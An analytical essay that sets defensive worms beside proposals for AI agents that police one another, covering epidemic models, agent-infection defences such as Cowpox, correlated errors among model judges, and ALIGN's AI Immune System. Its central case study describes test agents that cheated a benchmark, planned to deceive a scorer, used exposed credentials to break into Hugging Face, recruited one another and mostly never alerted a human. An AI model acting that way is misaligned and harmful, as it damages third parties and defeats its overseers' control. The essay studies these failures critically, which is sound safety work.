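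Hajime's protection was temporary. The worm existed only in a device's working memory, so a restart erased it and left the old password in place. Herwig and colleagues found that the median infection lasted only about five hours, and inferred that devices often restarted and caught Hajime again.

After each restart, the device was infected by whichever worm reached it first. Even if Hajime usually got there first, Mirai would probably infect the device after some restart. A defence that has to get there first every time has displaced its opponent without eliminating it. Criminal botnets compete in the same way. Trend Micro's *Worm War* describes groups taking infected routers from one another, and the owner gains nothing when one group wins.

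BrickerBot, which appeared in 2017, prevented reinfection by disabling devices. It deleted or corrupted essential files, often permanently. Its anonymous author called the project "Internet Chemotherapy" and claimed to have disabled more than ten million devices, a figure nobody has confirmed. Killer T cells also destroy infected cells to stop a virus, but the body can usually replace those cells, while BrickerBot's author left owners to replace their cameras and routers.

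### The case for acting without permission

People who leave a computer unpatched endanger others as well as themselves. The operators of the websites that went offline when Mirai attacked Dyn had no control over the cameras used in the attack, and most of the cameras' owners probably never knew their devices were involved. Asking for consent may be pointless if the owner can't be found or doesn't answer, and the machine keeps attacking other people in the meantime.

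Speed is another argument for counter-worms. Slammer, a worm released in January 2003, doubled every 8.5 seconds at its peak and infected more than 75,000 machines in ten minutes. *Using Predators to Combat Worms and Viruses* (2004) argues that distributing patches from central servers creates bottlenecks, and that removing all the bottlenecks would take an impractical number of servers. Counter-worms would avoid these bottlenecks because they spread on their own.

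However, a counter-worm helps against a fast attack only if it is ready in time. Welchia arrived a week after Blaster. To respond within minutes, a computer would have to produce the counter-worm automatically from the attacking one, leaving people almost no time to test it. Paxson judged a proposal to do this "as crazy as it sounds".

He also saw a danger in responding to warnings from other networks, because an attacker could send false ones to provoke a response that damaged the defenders. One remedy he mentioned was to require each warning to carry proof of an infection. AI systems that exchanged warnings about rogue agents would need similar proof, or a rogue could use false warnings to turn them against legitimate systems.

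Security practitioners had opposed self-spreading defences well before Welchia. Bontchev's *Are "Good" Computer Viruses Still a Bad Idea?* criticised researchers who kept insisting that viruses could be useful. When the Navy's network failed, the security researcher Nicholas Weaver wrote to a security mailing list that the case should be "the final nail in the coffin" for defensive worms (Weaver 2003, *Re*).

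Sean Sullivan of the security company F-Secure later told SecurityWeek that private companies could not ethically use such worms against criminals, although he thought governments might. His company would still detect and block them, because "a worm is a worm is a worm". That policy makes sense even if some worms are benign. Antivirus software can't verify an author's motives, and attackers could exploit an exception for friendly worms by imitating them.

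I find the practitioners' case stronger, mainly because nobody takes responsibility for the damage such a worm does. Investigators never publicly identified Welchia's author, so Air Canada had nobody to call for a repair or to sue. CrowdStrike's customers, by contrast, knew which company had caused the 2024 outage, and the company could withdraw its faulty file. If a defensive AI entered other people's systems to pursue a rogue AI, its owner would have to be identifiable and able to stop it and pay for what it broke.

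After the two worms struck, the Department of Veterans Affairs installed software that could patch its 300,000 PCs automatically, which let it act faster and still with consent. This doesn't help with machines whose owners do nothing, and governments have used the courts to deal with some of those. In January 2024 the US Justice Department announced that the FBI, with a judge's permission, had deleted malware from hundreds of American routers that hackers backed by the Chinese state had taken over. The FBI also blocked reinfection, but, as with Hajime, restarting the router would undo that protection.

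## Infections and cures in populations of language-model agents

The Blaster and Welchia worms entered computers through a flaw in Windows. Harmful content can enter an AI agent through almost anything the agent reads, because a language model receives its owner's instructions and a stranger's message in the same form and doesn't reliably tell them apart. If the content also leads the agent to pass it on, it can spread much like a worm.

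An infection may travel in a message, in the description of a software tool or in the memory where an agent stores past conversations. *Agent-Native Immune System* cites an attack in which three planted memory records controlled an agent's choice of tools more than 70 per cent of the time. In a 2024 simulation called Agent Smith, Xiangming Gu and colleagues gave one agent an altered image. The image spread through ordinary conversations among up to a million agents, which then produced harmful output.

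### The epidemic model

Epidemiologists often divide a population into susceptible, infected and recovered members. If *s*, *i* and *r* are their shares of the population, the simplest model is

ds/dt = −βsi

di/dt = βsi − γi

dr/dt = γi.

Here β is the rate at which one infected member would infect others if everyone else were susceptible, and γ is the rate at which infected members recover. An infection lasts 1/γ on average, so one early case causes about β/γ new ones, which is the basic reproduction number, R0. If β is 0.5 per day and γ is 0.1 per day, R0 is 5.

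If a share *v* of the population is already immune, each case causes only R0 × (1 − v) new ones. The outbreak shrinks when that number is below 1, which requires

v > 1 − 1/R0.

The immunity threshold is 50 per cent when R0 is 2, 80 per cent when it is 5, and 95 per cent when it is 20. A vaccine that protects only three-quarters of recipients can't stop an infection with an R0 of 5, even if everyone gets the vaccine. Some members still fall ill when immunity is above the threshold. With 90 per cent immune and an R0 of 5, each new arrival of the infection causes two cases on average, counting the first.

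AI agents can catch the same infection again, so the Agent Smith researchers used a model without a recovered group:

dp/dt = βp(1 − p)/2 − γp.

In this version *p* is the infected share, β is the chance that an infected agent infects its partner in a conversation, and γ is the chance that an infected agent recovers in one round. R0 is β/(2γ), where the 2 reflects the fact that only half the agents send images in any round. If R0 is above 1, the infected share settles at 1 − 1/R0, which is 80 per cent when R0 is 5.

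A larger population gives little protection. If every exposure causes an infection and no agent recovers, the number of infected agents at first grows by half each round. At that rate, it would grow 128-fold in 12 rounds and a million-fold in 34.

### Cowpox, a cure that spreads

Immunising 80 per cent of a population would be difficult if its agents belonged to thousands of owners. In *Cowpox*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this problem by using a cure that spreads by itself from a few defended agents.

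In one set of experiments, 128 simulated agents discussed images in pairs, usually for 64 rounds. In each round, a random half of the agents each chose an image from an album of ten and sent it to a partner with a question. The partner answered and kept the image. The attacker controlled one agent and planted an image that other agents would tend to choose and that made them produce harmful text.

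Four of the 128 agents, about 3 per cent, had the Cowpox defence. Each used a language model to check its own answers for harmful content. When this check flagged an answer, the agent replaced the suspect image with a cure, a harmless altered image that agents would choose even more readily than the infected one. The cure then spread through normal conversation. If R0 were 5, ordinary vaccination would require installing protection on 103 agents. Cowpox had to be installed on only four because the other 124 spread the cure without any new software.

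In a simplified mathematical model, Wu and colleagues proved that the cure eventually overcomes the infection if it converts infected agents faster than the infection converts cured ones. The proof assumes a very large population whose agents never forget a conversation. It sets no upper bound on how many agents become infected before then.

In the simulations, more than 95 per cent of infected agents recovered. After 50 rounds, at most about 3 per cent of all agents were infected, compared with 94 to 99 per cent in undefended populations. But roughly 90 per cent of agents had been infected at some point, and between 55 and 78 per cent were infected at once at the peak. Such temporary spread may be acceptable if the only damage is offensive text that someone can delete, but it would be a poor result if each infected agent could leak a secret or empty a bank account before it recovered.

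Adding defenders lowered the peak, to nearly 40 per cent with 16 defenders. Enlarging the population to as many as 512 agents while keeping four defenders made the peak later and higher.

The inspector didn't have to be very accurate. A single check was right 84.7 per cent of the time, and most of its errors were missed infections. The defended agents usually saw the harmful image several times, so they had more than one chance to catch it. A false alarm could release an unnecessary cure, although Wu and colleagues argue that this would be rare with so few defended agents.

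They also let the attacker obtain the cure and build a new harmful image from it. The resulting outbreak peaked much lower than the first. Their explanation is that the attacker's image has to attract agents and cause harm, whereas the cure only has to attract them. They tested only one such counterattack, not a long contest in which both sides kept adapting.

All the main experiments used LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model from 2023, in one simulated environment, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that other environments might give different results. The agents only talked about pictures. Infected agents kept accepting images from their partners, including the cure. A rogue agent could refuse anything that might change its behaviour, or behave well until it was ready to act. Nobody has tested Cowpox against an agent that does either.

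The cure also works without the consent of the agents' owners, as Welchia and Hajime did.

### A defence that each agent runs for itself

Ma, Yang and Zhang (2026) object in *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* that a spreading cure suppresses the infection without returning the population to normal. Cured agents repeatedly choose the cure, much as infected agents chose the harmful image, and their conversations become alike. Wu and colleagues had already noted that cures could make conversation monotonous.

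Ma and colleagues propose an alternative in which every agent checks itself before it talks to others. The agent simulates its next conversations while playing several characters. A healthy agent's characters choose different images and give different answers, so the defence treats the agent as infected if they all choose the same image and say similar things.

The defence then looks for the harmful image. A sudden change in the agent's simulated answers suggests a recent infection, so it deletes the newest image. Otherwise, it splits the album in half, tests each half, and keeps splitting any half that looks infected until three or fewer images remain, then deletes them.

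In simulations of 128 agents, infection never reached more than 5.47 per cent of the population. In most settings it spread to nobody, because the defence removed the harmful images before the first conversation. Ma and colleagues also compared the variety of images that agents chose over 64 rounds with the variety in an uninfected population:

| Model | No defence | Cowpox | Self-checking agents |
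|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 27% | 42% | 100% |
| InternVL2-8B | 14% | 18% | 54% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 64% | 61% | 100% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 33% | 34% | 96% |

These figures support the criticism of Cowpox, which preserved little more variety than no defence on three of the four models. The new defence does not always preserve variety either, since almost half was lost on InternVL2.

The same paper makes Cowpox look weaker at stopping infections than the original Cowpox paper did, partly because Ma and colleagues list the share of agents infected at earlier rounds: 8, 16 and 24. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, at least half the agents were still infected at round 32, and the share fell below 10 per cent only between rounds 35 and 40. Ma and colleagues' plots also show infections under Cowpox falling to zero later, so the two teams agree that Cowpox cures most agents after nearly all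 of them have been infected.

Every agent has to run the new defence, and simulating four characters takes twice as long as simulating one. In a separate test, the clean-up step removed 97.7 per cent of harmful images but kept only 80.6 per cent of harmless ones. Removing harmless images is a kind of autoimmune failure, though a mild one when only a few pictures are lost.

False alarms would be a larger problem where infections are rare. In tests on 800 agents, the defence wrongly flagged about 6 or 7 per cent of the healthy ones. If one agent in a thousand were infected, fewer than 2 per cent of the defence's alarms would be right. The paper says 70 per cent of the agents in this test were infected, but its accuracy figures fit a population in which 30 per cent were infected, so the results need checking.

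The best results also depend on the first infected agents running the defence and cleaning themselves. An agent infected by an outsider without its owner's knowledge might do that, but a rogue agent that controlled its own software could switch the defence off.

Ma and colleagues argue that an attacker would struggle to evade their method, because an infection spreads by making agents repeat themselves and the method detects repetition. They do not report testing it against an attacker who tried to evade it. A rogue agent that did not need to spread, or that wrote a different message to each target, might show no repetition.

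### What the Agent-Native Immune System proposes

Cowpox and the self-checking defence each deal with one kind of infection. *Agent-Native Immune System* describes a complete defence with six layers. The lowest is hardware that proves an agent's identity. The second is a barrier that keeps dangerous operations away from the model, and the third uses fixed rules to catch known attacks quickly. The fourth creates new "vaccines", the fifth audits communication between agents, and the sixth shares successful vaccines with the whole population.

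Some of these vaccines are ordinary rules and permissions. Others would alter the model's internal activity or add a small set of trained weights, and according to the paper, these should be harder to overcome with a cleverly worded message. Each vaccine would carry an expiry date and a signature proving where it came from.

Before release, a "Thymus Simulator" would test each vaccine on a collection of harmless behaviour and reject any vaccine that blocked too much of it. The typical limit is between 1 and 5 per cent, so an agent that took 1,000 harmless actions a day could have 10 to 50 of them blocked. Like the thymus, the simulator can only protect behaviour in its collection.

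The paper offers a conceptual framework and does not measure any of this. It reports no large experiments on how often the vaccines would block harmless actions, how quickly they would respond or how soon attackers would evade them. The attack success rates it quotes come from other researchers.

Its epidemic equations also contain two errors. Vaccinated agents that lose their protection disappear from the equations instead of becoming susceptible again, and newly made vaccines add agents to the population. Until these errors are fixed, the equations can't be used to work out how many agents to vaccinate.

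The proposal is still useful as a list of things to test. It also warns that heavy use of vaccines may speed up the evolution of attacks, as heavy use of antibiotics speeds up the evolution of resistant bacteria. The Cowpox experiments were too short to examine this danger.

### Monoculture and shared mistakes

In September 2003, a month after Blaster and Welchia, the security expert Dan Geer and six co-authors warned in *CyberInsecurity* that Microsoft's dominance had turned the world's computers into a monoculture, in which one flaw in Windows could expose most of them to the same attack. Geer and his co-authors wanted large organisations to run a mixture of systems.

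Using language models from several companies provides less diversity than it seems to. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered wrongly. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs picked the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they chose randomly among the wrong answers. Across 349 models on another, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

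Models from the same company or with the same underlying design made more similar mistakes. But accurate models also tended to share mistakes even when their companies and designs were different. Some of this agreement may come from the questions, since people can independently choose the same tempting wrong answer.

Shared mistakes weaken one model's oversight of another. A model that judges answers using its own knowledge will accept a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake. Kim and colleagues found that model judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company as the judge.

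Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how strongly similarity affects a judge's verdicts. Their measure builds on an earlier one, which corrects for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

Agreement here means both models are right or both are wrong. Two models that are each 90 per cent accurate would agree by chance on 82 per cent of questions, because both would be right on 81 per cent and both wrong on 1 per cent. If they actually agree on 91 per cent, κ is 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined the measure by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounting for the models' confidence.

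In one study, nine language models marked the answers of other models. The more similar a model was to the judge, the higher its marks, with an average correlation of 0.84. Models similar to a good judge are often good themselves, which explains part of the correlation, but the effect remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, the judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, with 51 per cent right against the smaller Qwen model's 41.

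Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. If that continues, AI overseers may share more blind spots just as their mistakes become harder for people to notice. However, the study shows only a correlation on exam-style questions and does not test whether one model can recognise another's harmful plans.

Later studies have estimated how many independent opinions a panel of models provides. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used the formula

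n_eff = k/[1 + (k − 1)φ],

where k is the number of judges and φ the average correlation between their errors. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another. Their φ was 0.391, which makes nine judges worth about 2.2 independent ones. At the same correlation, even an unlimited number would be worth only 1/φ, or about 2.6.

When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time. Had they been equally accurate but independent, the figure would have been 99.99 per cent. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. People aren't fully independent either, but human annotators measured in the same way were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges, depending on the set of sentences.

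Two newer studies found the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent.

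Adding a different kind of check may help more than adding another model. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) argues that average measures such as Kohli's can miss the value of a check that matters only in a few cases, such as those where one vote decides the result. It cites a system that uses a logic program when five models split three to two. A logic program can settle only questions that someone can state formally, so it would help little in judging whether an agent's vague message was an attempt to recruit others.

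### Why many copies are not many defenders

In Kohli's formula, exact copies of one model that see the same evidence and run in the same way have a φ of 1, so a thousand of them count as one judge. Training the copies separately helps only in part. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* compared two judges that differed only in the random starting point of their training, and their errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

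A thousand copies of an agent can watch a thousand times as many conversations as one, and together they may have more computing power than a rogue agent. But these advantages don't help if the rogue's behaviour looks harmless to all of them.

Content that infects one copy of a model will probably infect the others, so the defenders can also catch and spread the infection. Wu and colleagues found some evidence that variety reduces this risk. When they randomly gave each agent one of two models and one of two systems for choosing images, the infection spread less well and Cowpox worked almost as well as before.

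Uniformity does make repairs easier. According to *Agent-Native Immune System*, developers could make a single version of one type of vaccine and reuse it in every agent built on the same model. With a mixture of models, they might have to make and test several versions while the infection kept spreading among unvaccinated agents.

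## The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, July 2026

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nearly all of them were copies of one model, and nobody had told them to attack anyone. Unlike the simulations of infected agents, this was a real case in which part of a large population of agents acted outside its permitted limits.

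*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest account of the agents' behaviour. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, wrote it with Redwood Research. Three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. OpenAI chose the period they could examine and could remove non-public information, though the investigators state that they noted any removal important to their conclusions. OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day as METR's.

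### From a test to an attack

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them, each in a sandbox meant to isolate it from the internet and from other agents. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI says it had trained for persistence and working with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model.

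The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some found they could leave messages for one another on a service meant only for installing software. The main message board began late on 8 July with one agent's request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

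The agents soon worked out the benchmark's answers. But they expected an automated scorer to read the record of their work and reject answers they had got by cheating, so they organised large projects to deceive it. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI never used such a check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

They turned to Hugging Face for clues about the scorer. On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed online, and early the next morning it extracted the first data from the company's servers. During that day, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering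 with its public models or datasets.

### Why so many joined

METR used AI to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Each agent could have several motives. Ninety-seven hoped to learn about the scorer or gain access to it, 25 had an assignment from another agent, and 21 wrote about helping their peers. The investigators did not check the classifications in detail.

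Some agents clearly recruited others. One coordinator sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. But most of the 100 apparently joined without an assignment, after reading about a success that looked useful. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

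The attack seems to have involved little malice. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said in Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". A defence that looked only for hostile intentions could have missed the whole attack.

The attack also spread differently from the infections in the epidemic models, which pass between pairs of agents. In those models, immune agents protect the others by breaking chains of transmission. On a shared board, one message can reach every reader directly, as a contaminated well can infect a whole village. When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours. If 80 per cent of them had been certain to refuse, about 107 would still have read the same messages and could have joined, whereas closing the board would have protected them all.

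Some agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing, because the results might help other agents cheat. Agents that hesitated sometimes came under pressure to keep their promises. Immune cells make similar sacrifices for the body, but these agents made theirs for a group whose projects harmed Hugging Face.

The group also developed checks on its own members. Agents could veto a plan or ask others to hold off. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically. By the end of 13 July, at least 19 agents had posted keys and sent 429 signed messages. A distributed defence would need tools like these, but the agents used them mainly to keep their shared projects running smoothly.

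### What the other 500 did

About 500 agents used the board without joining the attack, and METR does not break down what they did. By METR's figures, over 90 per cent of the 533 established agents joined, so at most about 50 of the 500 came from that group. Many of the rest had probably stopped running before the attack began or reached the board after it had faded, so it would be a mistake to count all 500 as refusals.

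One agent refused outright, judging that another agent's activity was malicious and deciding to avoid it, but the investigators describe no effect on the other agents. A second agent decided against restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risks, but kept using credentials it had no right to use.

In the clearest case of one agent restraining another, an agent asked the board to consent to or veto its plan to email the owner of a private dataset and ask for access. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person into giving access), and the first agent obeyed. The veto carries the same name as the agent that had found the exposed credentials and extracted the first data, so an agent could apparently object to one tactic and still take a leading part in the attack.

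There may have been more refusals, because some of the searches for ethical objections covered only 10 to 30 transcripts. The search for attempts to alert a human covered all of the roughly 1,300 available transcripts. It found three to six agents that considered raising an alarm, but none that did. Some treated alerting a human as outside their task. Others saw no way to contact anyone and did not look for one. A few raised their concerns on the board instead, including one that called for urgent containment after it saw an exposed private key.

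If each of the 1,200 agents had independently had a 1 per cent chance of alerting someone, the chance that all of them would stay silent would have been 0.99^1200, or about six in a million. So either each agent's chance was much lower than 1 per cent or the agents were far from independent. Both are plausible for copies of one model, which tend to share errors.

The same calculation offers some hope for distributed defence, because a report from a single agent might have been enough. OpenAI could have given the agents an easy way to contact staff and told them to use it, but the investigation cannot show how many would have done so.

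The investigators also had to rely on AI for most of the reading. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 per cent of the attacking agents, and found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. In one case, it failed to make clear that an agent's attempt to change Hugging Face's private code was malicious and deceptive. A second copy reviewed the same behaviour and suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem, because other agents had approved the change. METR found no specific evidence that either copy had tried to mislead, but could not rule out deception. The second copy's review made the analysis less accurate, which is a practical warning against checking one AI's judgement with another copy of the same AI.

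### Who detected and stopped the attack

The attack had weakened considerably before Hugging Face shut it out. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same time. All eleven leading coordinators that METR identified had stopped by early that day. The investigators do not know why, though they suspect an outside process ended the runs.

Hugging Face's monitoring system uses a language model to separate serious signals from routine noise, and a combination of those signals exposed the attack. Staff responded around the clock, removed the agents' footholds and replaced the stolen credentials. The company cut off the remaining agents on 13 July.

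Hugging Face's disclosure does not give the time of its first alarm, so readers cannot tell how quickly the defensive AI worked. The agents had access for between 43 and 67 hours, counting from the first extraction of data at about 04:40 UTC on 11 July. They took less than 13 of those hours to go from running code on one machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. The attack happened over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alert system so that a serious alert reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

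AI also helped Hugging Face work out what had happened by analysing more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. The company first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model they could run on their own computers. These false positives came when the company most needed help, and they could also block AI defenders built on another company's models.

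OpenAI had received warnings well before Hugging Face did, as its technical report sets out:

| Date | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Agents' traffic caused an outage, and staff found that agents had taken control of the shared software service | Took the service offline and revoked credentials |
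| 7 July | The repaired system was ready | Resumed the evaluations |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | Asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data |
| 19–20 July | Another alert led staff to evidence linking the agents to Hugging Face | Informed Hugging Face and stopped ExploitGym |
| 23–25 July | The investigation continued | Shut down the family of research models, then stopped all related training and use |

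OpenAI therefore connected its agents with the attack 23 days after the first alert in the table and nine days after the first extraction of data. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. The leaders responsible for handling incidents had not understood the significance of the message board.

Central shutdown came too late to stop the attack on Hugging Face, but it was still necessary because by 19 July agents were breaking into OpenAI's own systems. Agents running on a different internal model had found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. The threat could return after the original outbreak had died down, as dormant HIV can.

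OpenAI had already erased one message board on 6 July, but agents created new ones two days later. OpenAI notes that the research model was in training while earlier agents were using such boards. If the model learned to use them then, erasing the messages would not have removed the habit. OpenAI locked away that family of models, but it found and shut down one more version on 29 July.

OpenAI could shut the agents down centrally because they depended on its computers. A rogue agent that had copied itself to computers elsewhere could have survived such a shutdown.

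### What the case says about containment

The attack is strong evidence against the idea that AIs will restrain one another simply because there are many of them. The agents often recognised that the attack was out of bounds, so detection was not the main problem. Almost none saw that as a reason to stop, and even the one that refused did not interfere with the others.

The agents that stayed out of the attack would not have helped Hugging Face either, however many there were. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which means at least 20,000, so the 700 attackers were at most 3.5 per cent of them. The investigation covered only the agents that used the board, but even if all the others behaved perfectly, they were working on separate tasks and none had the job of protecting anyone.

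But the case does not test the strongest version of the containment argument. The agents came from one developer and had similar tasks, and none was assigned to guard against the others. A population with varied models and dedicated defenders might have done much better. Several safeguards were also missing. OpenAI claims that the guardrails it uses in its products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. METR did not investigate that claim, but thought that the filters OpenAI had switched off would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

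A smaller incident that July shows the value of a defender with a clear responsibility. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent submitted malicious code to a software project, and the human maintainer rejected it. Unlike the agents on the message board, a maintainer has a duty to protect the project and the authority to refuse changes.

OpenAI's agents produced a message or file about every six seconds on average for five days, too many for one person to review. Hugging Face used AI to sort the signals quickly and kept its staff responsible for the response, but the agents were still inside its systems for about two days.

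## Proposals for AIs that police one another

None of the agents that OpenAI was testing in July had the job of guarding Hugging Face or restraining the others. Several people have proposed giving AI systems that kind of job. The proposals differ mainly in who would appoint the guards and how much humans would still decide.

### The AI Immune System

The most detailed plan comes from the AI Alignment Network (ALIGN), where a group headed by Hiroshi Yamakawa of the University of Tokyo leads the work. *AI Immune System (AIS)* describes a design in which AI agents watch one another and pass anything suspicious up through four layers.

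1. Edge Sensors monitor agents' activity logs and their use of computing resources.
2. Local Guardians combine those signals and can respond at once, for example by isolating a program or limiting its resources.
3. Regional Hubs handle wider threats. Thousands of monitoring computers would reach a joint decision in one to three seconds, even if some of them were compromised.
4. The Global Nervous Net gathers patterns of attack from around the world and updates the system's policies.

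One of the planned tools would record where an agent's code came from and how it has changed. Another would turn each agent's behaviour into a long list of numbers and flag departures from the normal pattern. The second matters more against a rogue copy of a trusted model, because the copy's code history would look normal.

ALIGN claims that the whole sequence would take 15 to 30 seconds. According to the AI Alignment Network's *Why We Need an AI Immune System Now*, errors can spread through 50 or more systems in tens of seconds, while people notice after 10 minutes and can act only after 30 minutes. If a rogue agent spread from one system to 50 in 30 seconds, doubling at a steady rate, it would have reached about seven after 15 seconds, so it could matter a lot whether the sequence takes 15 seconds or 30.

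Nobody has measured that response time, because most of the system doesn't exist yet. The design also refers the most severe threats to human judgement, which takes far longer than 30 seconds. In those cases, keeping the promise depends on isolating the agent until somebody decides what to do with it.

ALIGN plans to give the AIs more autonomy in stages:

| Period | What the AIs would do | What people would do |
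|---|---|---|
| 2026–2027 | Detect threats and recommend responses | Make the decisions |
| 2027–2032 | Handle known threats, with Regional Hubs in operation | Stay involved in new kinds of case |
| 2032–2035 | Run the system almost on their own | Very little |

In the last stage, the system would watch for catastrophic actions by people as well as by AIs. A mistake would then be more serious than the loss of a harmless program, because the system could act against a person with almost nobody checking its decision.

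The top layer also makes the plan less decentralised than the comparison with immunity suggests. A wrong policy from the Global Nervous Net could reach every region at once, much as CrowdStrike's faulty file reached millions of computers.

### What ALIGN has tested

ALIGN's first test was a public contest, the Detection Challenge, which opened on 1 April 2026 with prizes worth $3,000 in total. Contestants had to write programs that labelled conversations between AI agents as harmful or harmless. The contest concerns only the Edge Sensors, and the AI Alignment Network's *AI Immune System* (2026) calls it the first empirical test of a core component.

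The conversations were to come from insurance assessment. In the first of three planned stages, agents openly agree to inflate a claim and split the difference. In the second, they use code words, and in an optional third, several agents form a cartel. Some agents coordinate in ways that benefit everyone, including people, and the organisers label those conversations harmless, so a program that flagged all cooperation would do badly.

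The contest rules published by its host, Bitgrit (2026), barred entrants from using commercial models such as GPT or Claude and required each entry to run on one modest graphics processor. This is sensible for a sensor that has to be cheap enough to run almost everywhere. The contest closed on 31 May and the organisers planned to name the winners on 30 June, but no results appear to be public.

Even excellent results would show only that a program can recognise misconduct in a fixed set of transcripts. The agents in the transcripts could not change their behaviour to escape the detector, and no one had to isolate a running agent or get thousands of computers to agree on a response. A detector that is highly accurate in a contest can also produce mostly false alarms in a population where rogues are rare.

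### Whether an imperfect defence is better than none

Yamakawa thinks a society of AI agents faces a choice between monitoring one another imperfectly and not doing so at all. He compares this to the immune system. A person without one could die from a small cut, while a person with an ordinary, fallible one usually recovers.

His main example is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Tens of thousands of agents joined within a week, and attacks and manipulation spread faster than the human operators could respond. But it is hard to know what the agents did on their own. *Personality Self-Replicators* points out that people faked some posts and heavily prompted agents to write others, and that outsiders often couldn't tell which posts these were.

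The comparison with a body that has no immune system also makes the choice look easier than it is, because computer networks already have access controls, monitoring software and security staff. The case for AIs policing one another depends on what they would add to these. A partial defence could make things worse if it encouraged people to take more risks. Suppose it stops half of all attacks, but companies feel safe enough to release twice as many agents, and the number of attacks doubles. The same number of attacks would succeed as before, and society would also bear any harm the defence did by mistake.

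The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that people cannot fully explain, predict, control or monitor a sufficiently advanced AI. Yamakawa accepts this, but thinks the difficulty depends on who does the monitoring. By his count, about a third of Yampolskiy's arguments rest on human limits, such as slow reactions, that don't apply when the monitor is another AI. Other problems, such as watching a very large number of agents, become less severe.

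The remaining arguments apply to any monitor. For example, nobody can detect a new ability before it appears, and cryptographers have proved under standard assumptions that a developer can hide a backdoor in a model so well that no practical test will find it. For these cases, Yamakawa relies on spotting harmful behaviour quickly once it begins. Yampolskiy also doubts that AI monitors would work, mainly because they could not predict another AI's abilities. The AI Alignment Network replies that its monitors would look for abnormal behaviour, just as an immune system can recognise a virus without understanding its intentions.

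Using AIs to monitor other AIs is a reasonable answer to the problem of speed. It is much weaker against an AI that behaves well until it is strong enough to act openly. And if people can't follow what a million agents are doing, they will also struggle to tell whether the agents' monitors are honest.

### Standards that emerge among AIs

A monitor needs a standard for what counts as deviant. ALIGN argues that people can't keep supplying one, because AI systems outgrow human tests, learn to recognise when they are being tested, and exploit loopholes. It proposes letting standards emerge from interactions among AIs, people and mixed groups, an approach it calls Emergent Machine Ethics. People would still define the standards in the first phase, and the shift to emergent standards would begin in the second.

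ALIGN expects these standards to be stable because every member of an AI society has an interest in keeping that society going. It adds that digital beings have less reason to exploit one another than animals do, since they can copy information with almost no effort and share knowledge without using it up. But agents also need processors and electricity, and a chip that is busy running one agent can't do the same work for another. A rogue that wanted to run more copies of itself would still have a motive to take those resources from others.

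Researchers could test the proposal directly by giving a population of agents a task in which they all gain by harming outsiders, and seeing whether the agents come to treat that harm as deviant. The attack on Hugging Face came close to this experiment, and the agents used the norms they developed, such as keeping promises, to organise the attack. A monitor that learned what was normal from the message board at the height of the attack would have flagged the few agents that did not take part.

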